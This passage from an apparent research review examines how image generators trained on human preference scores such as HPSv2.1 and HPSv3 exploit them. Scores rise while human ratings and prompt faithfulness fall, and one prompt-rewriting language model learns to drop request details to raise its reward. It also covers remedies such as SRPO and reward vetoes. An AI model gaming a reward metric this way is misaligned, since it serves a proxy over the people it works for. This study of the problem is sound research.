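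The same training improved the smaller of two Janus-Pro models on WISE, the world-knowledge benchmark. GPT-4o grades images generated from prompts such as a request for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival. Consistency with the prompt makes up 70% of the overall score.

| WISE score | 1B model, before | 1B model, after HPS | 7B model, before | 7B model, after HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
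| Consistency with prompt | 0.242 | 0.296 | 0.434 | 0.416 |
| Realism | 0.355 | 0.452 | 0.547 | 0.475 |
| Aesthetics | 0.379 | 0.612 | 0.553 | 0.653 |
| Overall | 0.278 | 0.359 | 0.469 | 0.451 |

The smaller model improved in every respect, while the larger one's images became more attractive but less realistic and less consistent. A weak generator may make many images with obvious faults that HPS detects, which leaves room for real improvement. A stronger generator has less to gain from correcting such faults and may start learning the score's errors sooner. Two models are too few to establish this explanation, but they do show that training on HPS does not always make a generator less faithful.

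HPS also helped when combined with the object detector. The 7B model scored 0.516 overall when trained on both, compared with 0.469 when trained on the detector alone. The detector may have limited the damage to the requested objects while HPS improved the rest of the image.

The researchers also made a reward to catch defects by repeatedly rewording a question to a VLM until the VLM's answers separated clean images from defective ones. The reward was right on 80% of the 202 pairs. They had tuned the wording on about 200 images, so this figure may be too high if those images overlap with the pairs. Adding this reward raised the realism score of the HPS-trained 7B model from 0.475 to 0.661 but lowered its aesthetic score from 0.653 to 0.582.

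### When human ratings and the score separate

Shen and colleagues provide the clearest comparison with human judgement. They trained copies of FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 with several methods, including DRaFT, ReFL (the gradient method from *ImageReward*) and DanceGRPO (a reinforcement learning method). For each of 500 prompts, five trained annotators graded the images as excellent, good, pass or fail. The table gives the average HPSv2.1 score and the percentage of images graded excellent.

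| Training method | HPSv2.1 | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original FLUX.1-dev) | 0.289 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 3.1 |
| DRaFT | 0.296 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 4.7 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 3.7 |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 38.9 | 40.5 | 29.4 |

DanceGRPO raised the score from 0.289 to 0.297, but the share of excellent overall ratings fell from 5.3% to 3.7%. Shen and colleagues' proposed method, Semantic Relative Preference Optimization (SRPO), left the score at 0.289 and raised the share of excellent ratings to 29.4%.

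The fall for DanceGRPO is less certain than the gain for SRPO. If the five ratings of each image are closely related, they give little more information than 500 independent ratings would, and a difference of 1.6 points could be due to chance. The share of excellent ratings also doesn't show changes among the lower grades. But all four methods that raised HPSv2.1 have fewer excellent overall ratings than the original, so there is no sign that raising the score produced more excellent images.

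Other preference scores did not reveal the problem, since all four of these methods also raised PickScore and ImageReward. Direct-Align and SRPO have almost the same average PickScore (23.03 and 23.04), but people rated SRPO's images excellent more than seven times as often. This casts doubt on the common safeguard of training on one preference score and using another to check for reward hacking. Clark and colleagues, for example, used PickScore to check for overfitting to HPSv2.

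### How SRPO subtracts two scores

SRPO uses the same preference model as the other methods but scores each image twice, with prompts that differ only in their opening phrase. The first prompt opens with a desired quality, such as "Realistic photo", and the second with an unwanted one, such as "CG Render".

reward = score(image, desired phrase + prompt) − score(image, unwanted phrase + prompt)

Suppose a glossy image scores 0.30 with the first prompt and 0.31 with the second, and a natural-looking one scores 0.28 and 0.26. An ordinary reward based on the first prompt would favour the glossy image. SRPO subtracts the second score from the first, which gives −0.01 for the glossy image and +0.02 for the natural-looking one, so it favours the natural-looking one.

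As in the fixed-image test, any part of the score that is the same for both prompts cancels out, including a general bonus for gloss or saturation. The method's success suggests that HPSv2.1 had learned something about realism that its ordinary score barely reflected.

SRPO both subtracts the bias and steers the generator towards realism. Direct-Align, which uses the same basic training method with the ordinary score, had only 3.9% excellent ratings, so the new reward made a large difference. But the table doesn't separate the effect of cancelling the bias from the effect of steering towards realism. The annotators were also grading realism and detail, which Shen and colleagues had set out to improve, whereas HPDv2's raters had mainly judged attractiveness. These different criteria may explain some of the gap between the score and the ratings.

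### Public votes and faithfulness

*Arena-T2I Hard* compares how well generators follow difficult prompts with how highly the public ranks those generators. The benchmark has 310 prompts from Arena's users, averaging about 430 words each. Gemini 3 Flash answers a checklist of about 30 questions per prompt for each image, and the image's score is the share of "yes" answers, as in Ban and colleagues' faithfulness score.

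Some questions depend on others. For "a red cat sitting on a blue chair", the checklist asks whether there is a cat, whether the cat is red, whether there is a chair, whether the chair is blue, and whether the cat is sitting on the chair. If there is no cat, the questions about its colour and position automatically count as "no". An image of an empty blue chair therefore scores 2 out of 5, even if it also contains a red cushion.

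| Generator | Faithfulness | Public rank |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 0.855 | 3 |
| Grok Imagine | 0.849 | 8 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 0.796 | 4 |
| Recraft V4 | 0.787 | 29 |
| Wan 2.6 | 0.768 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 0.768 | 14 |
| GPT Image 1 | 0.722 | 27 |
| Imagen 4 Ultra | 0.680 | 17 |
| Imagen 4 | 0.659 | 22 |
| Hunyuan Image 3.0 | 0.609 | 15 |
| Ideogram 3 | 0.523 | 42 |

The researchers' claim that a high public rank fails to predict faithfulness is stronger than their table supports. The rank correlation between the two is about 0.65, which is fairly strong, though with only 11 generators the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. The three generators with the highest public ranks are also the three most faithful, and the one with the lowest rank is the least faithful.

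Elsewhere, the paper calls public rank a weak proxy for faithfulness, which fits the data better. Among the seven generators in the middle of the table, the correlation between the two is about −0.34. Their public scores range only from 1109 to 1152, and a user choosing between them would learn little about faithfulness from the votes. Recraft V4 has the lowest public rank of the seven but is the most faithful.

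The faithfulness scores seem sound. Gemini 3 Flash's answers matched a human annotator's on 93% of 1,810 questions about other images. When GPT-5.4 wrote the questions instead of Gemini 3 Pro, no generator moved more than one place in the ranking. Google's models wrote and answered the questions, which could have favoured Google's generators. One of these came first, but Google's two Imagen generators came eighth and ninth.

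The comparison is between a checklist and human votes, with no preference model involved. If the voters cared more about looks than about the details of a prompt, a model trained on their votes would be right to copy that preference. The votes also cover all kinds of prompts, most far shorter than those in the benchmark. Testing whether people overlook mistakes on long prompts would require votes on images made from the benchmark's prompts.

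### HPSv3 up, faithfulness down

*Arena-T2I Hard* also trained two generators on different rewards, using about 10,000 ordinary Arena prompts. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, 1,000 steps of training on HPSv3 raised the average HPSv3 score by 33% and lowered faithfulness by about 14%. Training on the checklist alone raised faithfulness by 8% but did not raise HPSv3 or PickScore.

The 33% is a poor measure of the size of the change because HPSv3 has no natural zero. A rise from 6 to 8 is 33%, but adding 10 to every score would make it 12.5%. The fall in faithfulness is easier to interpret because that score is the share of questions answered "yes".

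The best results came from combining PickScore with the checklist. When two rewards are added, one that varies much more than the other can dominate the total. Suppose image A scores 9 for preference and 0.5 on the checklist, and image B scores 8 and 0.9. A has the higher total, 9.5 to 8.9. But if the standard deviations within the group are 1 for preference and 0.2 for the checklist, A leads by one standard deviation on preference and B leads by two on the checklist. Each reward was therefore divided by its standard deviation before the two were added, so B would win.

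With FLUX.1-dev, this combination raised faithfulness by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%. Training on PickScore alone lowered faithfulness by 1.1%, and training on the checklist alone lowered PickScore by 2.5%. The separate scaling seems to matter much less than the choice of rewards. The separately scaled version won 51.3% of comparisons against a version trained on a plain weighted sum, a margin that could easily be chance.

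The trade-off between preference and faithfulness is also less consistent than the HPSv3 result suggests. The researchers tested the trained generators on the hard prompts, with these faithfulness scores:

| Reward used in training | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.328 | 0.446 |
| HPSv3 | 0.281 | 0.468 |
| PickScore | 0.353 | 0.463 |
| ImageReward | 0.331 | 0.425 |
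| Four preference scores together | 0.322 | 0.461 |
| PickScore and checklist | 0.405 | 0.529 |

Training with HPSv3 lowered faithfulness for Stable Diffusion and raised it slightly for FLUX.1-dev. Faithfulness rose in five of the eight runs that used only preference scores, though some of the changes were tiny. Only the Stable Diffusion runs included a penalty for drifting from the original generator, so a missing penalty can't explain why Stable Diffusion did worse with HPSv3.

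People also cast 1,899 votes comparing images from the Stable Diffusion versions. They chose the combined version over the original 55.9% of the time, over the PickScore version 56.2% of the time, over the HPSv3 version 63.0% of the time, and over the ImageReward version 95.5% of the time. If the Bradley–Terry formula holds across these comparisons, people would choose the HPSv3 version over the original about 43% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash compared the two directly and chose the HPSv3 version only 32.9% of the time, so it may have exaggerated how much worse that version was.

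The ImageReward result is the most surprising, because the ImageReward version was as faithful as the original on the hard prompts (0.331 against 0.328). The checklist did not detect what people disliked about its images. Reward hacking can therefore spoil an image's appearance as well as its faithfulness, and a checklist alone does not guard against the damage to appearance.

### Raising the score without changing the generator

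A trained generator may produce images unlike any that the preference model learned from. Lim and Gandelsman (2026), in *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models*, made this less likely by leaving the generator unchanged and training a language model to choose the generator's settings for each prompt. The language model could reword the prompt, write a "negative prompt" listing things to avoid, or change the guidance scale or the schedule for removing noise. It could also vary these settings while an image was being generated.

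They first trained the language model on HPSv3. For each of 240 user requests, they used both HPSv3 and Gemini to compare the new image with one made under the default settings. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the new image won, so 50% means no change.

| Setting controlled | SD 3.5, by HPSv3 | SD 3.5, by Gemini | FLUX.1-dev, by HPSv3 | FLUX.1-dev, by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
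| Prompt | 65.4 | 37.7 | 67.5 | 12.5 |
| Negative prompt | 73.8 | 57.3 | 42.5 | 65.8 |
| Guidance scale | 63.3 | 42.3 | 65.0 | 47.4 |
| Noise schedule | 47.9 | 52.7 | 65.8 | 57.9 |

HPSv3 and Gemini disagreed most when the language model could rewrite the prompt. In that setting, the language model learned to ignore small but important details in the user's request and produce a more attractive picture. With FLUX.1-dev, the new image had the higher HPSv3 score for 67.5% of requests, but Gemini chose it for only 12.5%. The other settings gave mixed results, and in two cases both judges favoured the new images.

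Lim and Gandelsman illustrate the bias with a request for a black-and-white picture of a White House hallway. HPSv3 gave a colour image 10.95 and a black-and-white one 9.28. From that gap, the simple Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 84% of people would choose the colour image. Raters who gave little weight to the prompt might choose it, but the person who made the request presumably wouldn't.

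When they trained on Gemini's verdicts instead and let the language model rewrite the prompt, the new FLUX.1-dev images won 60.3% of comparisons according to Gemini and 57.5% according to HPSv3. HPSv3 therefore detected some improvement even when it wasn't the training target. In a user study with Stable Diffusion 3.5, people also favoured the images from Gemini-based training over the defaults, by 55.8% on ordinary requests. People did not judge the images from HPSv3-based training, so the 12.5% figure depends on Gemini alone.

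### Safeguards around the Arena preference model

Ban and colleagues built a preference model from 5 million Arena votes, but they still needed other rewards alongside it. When they trained FLUX.2-dev on this model's score alone, the best version won only 50.7% of comparisons with the original, with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. The same training on Ideogram 4, which renders text well, gave a win rate of 26.6%.

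They then added the checklist from *Arena-T2I Hard*, which raised the figure for FLUX.2-dev to 58.9%. But a checklist can encourage clutter. When one prompt asked for toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the generator added a solid wooden horse. Ban and colleagues therefore penalised unrequested additions, but only for prompts that left little room for them, such as one for a spaceship "with no background", and not for open-ended prompts such as "cat in red moccasins". The penalty raised the figure to 64.2%.

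Next, they examined 205 failures and found two recurring problems. The generator had begun to add garbled text, and to make photographic images when the prompt asked for another style. They had a VLM look for these problems and cancel any preference reward the image had earned:

new preference reward = old reward − veto × max(old reward, 0)

The veto is 1 if the VLM finds a problem and 0 otherwise. A flagged image with a reward of 1.5 drops to 0, while one with a reward of −0.5 is unchanged. Passing the check adds nothing to the reward, so the generator can't raise its reward by finding new ways to pass. When Ban and colleagues instead gave points for passing the checks, the win rate was 52.6%, compared with 63.5% for the veto.

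The version with vetoes did not beat the earlier one overall (63.5% against 64.2%), though it rendered text more cleanly. Averaging the two versions' weight changes produced a generator that won 66.0% of comparisons with the original. In blind public votes, its Arena score was 69 points higher than the original's, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. This is good evidence that a preference score can help train a better generator when other rewards restrain it.

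Both these votes and the preference model's training data came from Arena. The result therefore shows that the generator pleased more of Arena's users, perhaps partly by appealing to tastes that other people don't share.

More votes made the score a better training reward. Ban and colleagues repeated the training with preference models that had learned from different amounts of data, keeping the checklist and the penalty for additions. The trained generator won 53.7% of comparisons with the original when the preference model had learned from 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with the full set. Some of the score's faults probably come from having too few examples, because more votes of the same kind would be unlikely to help this much if the faults came only from the voters' tastes.

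### Does failure in training matter for ranking?

Defenders of preference scores can object that these failures don't show that the scores rank generators poorly. In the made-up example about saturation, the score measured ordinary images very well and became misleading only when a generator exploited it. HPSv3 had a rank correlation of 0.94 with human judgement on Ma and colleagues' benchmark, and a later training failure doesn't change that result.

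The outcome of training also depends on more than the score. SRPO and DanceGRPO used the same preference model on the same generator, with very different results. Training on HPSv3 made Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium less faithful but did not have this effect on FLUX.1-dev. Judging a score by its effects on the generators trained on it would therefore lead to contradictory conclusions.

The objection is much weaker once developers have trained some of the competing generators on preference scores. The table from Shen and colleagues ranks six versions of a generator. HPSv2.1 puts SRPO level with the original in last place, although people rated SRPO "excellent" far more often than any other version. An evaluator using HPSv2.1 would therefore choose the wrong version. ImageReward would do no better, since it gives SRPO almost the same score as the original. Anyone who compares generators by preference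 score needs to know how their developers trained them.

Some of the faults also affect images from generators not trained on the score. Lim and Gandelsman's generators were unchanged, yet HPSv3 favoured the colour image over the black-and-white one. Averaging over thousands of prompts won't remove such errors if one generator follows requests for unusual styles more often than another, and the more faithful generator would then rank lower than it should.

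Human votes at regular points in a training run would help show how high a score can rise before it stops being informative. Ban and colleagues compared versions from five points in each run with the original generator, but used a VLM as the judge. If people made the same comparisons, evaluators could see the score at which votes stop improving, and whether the generators they want to rank are already past it.
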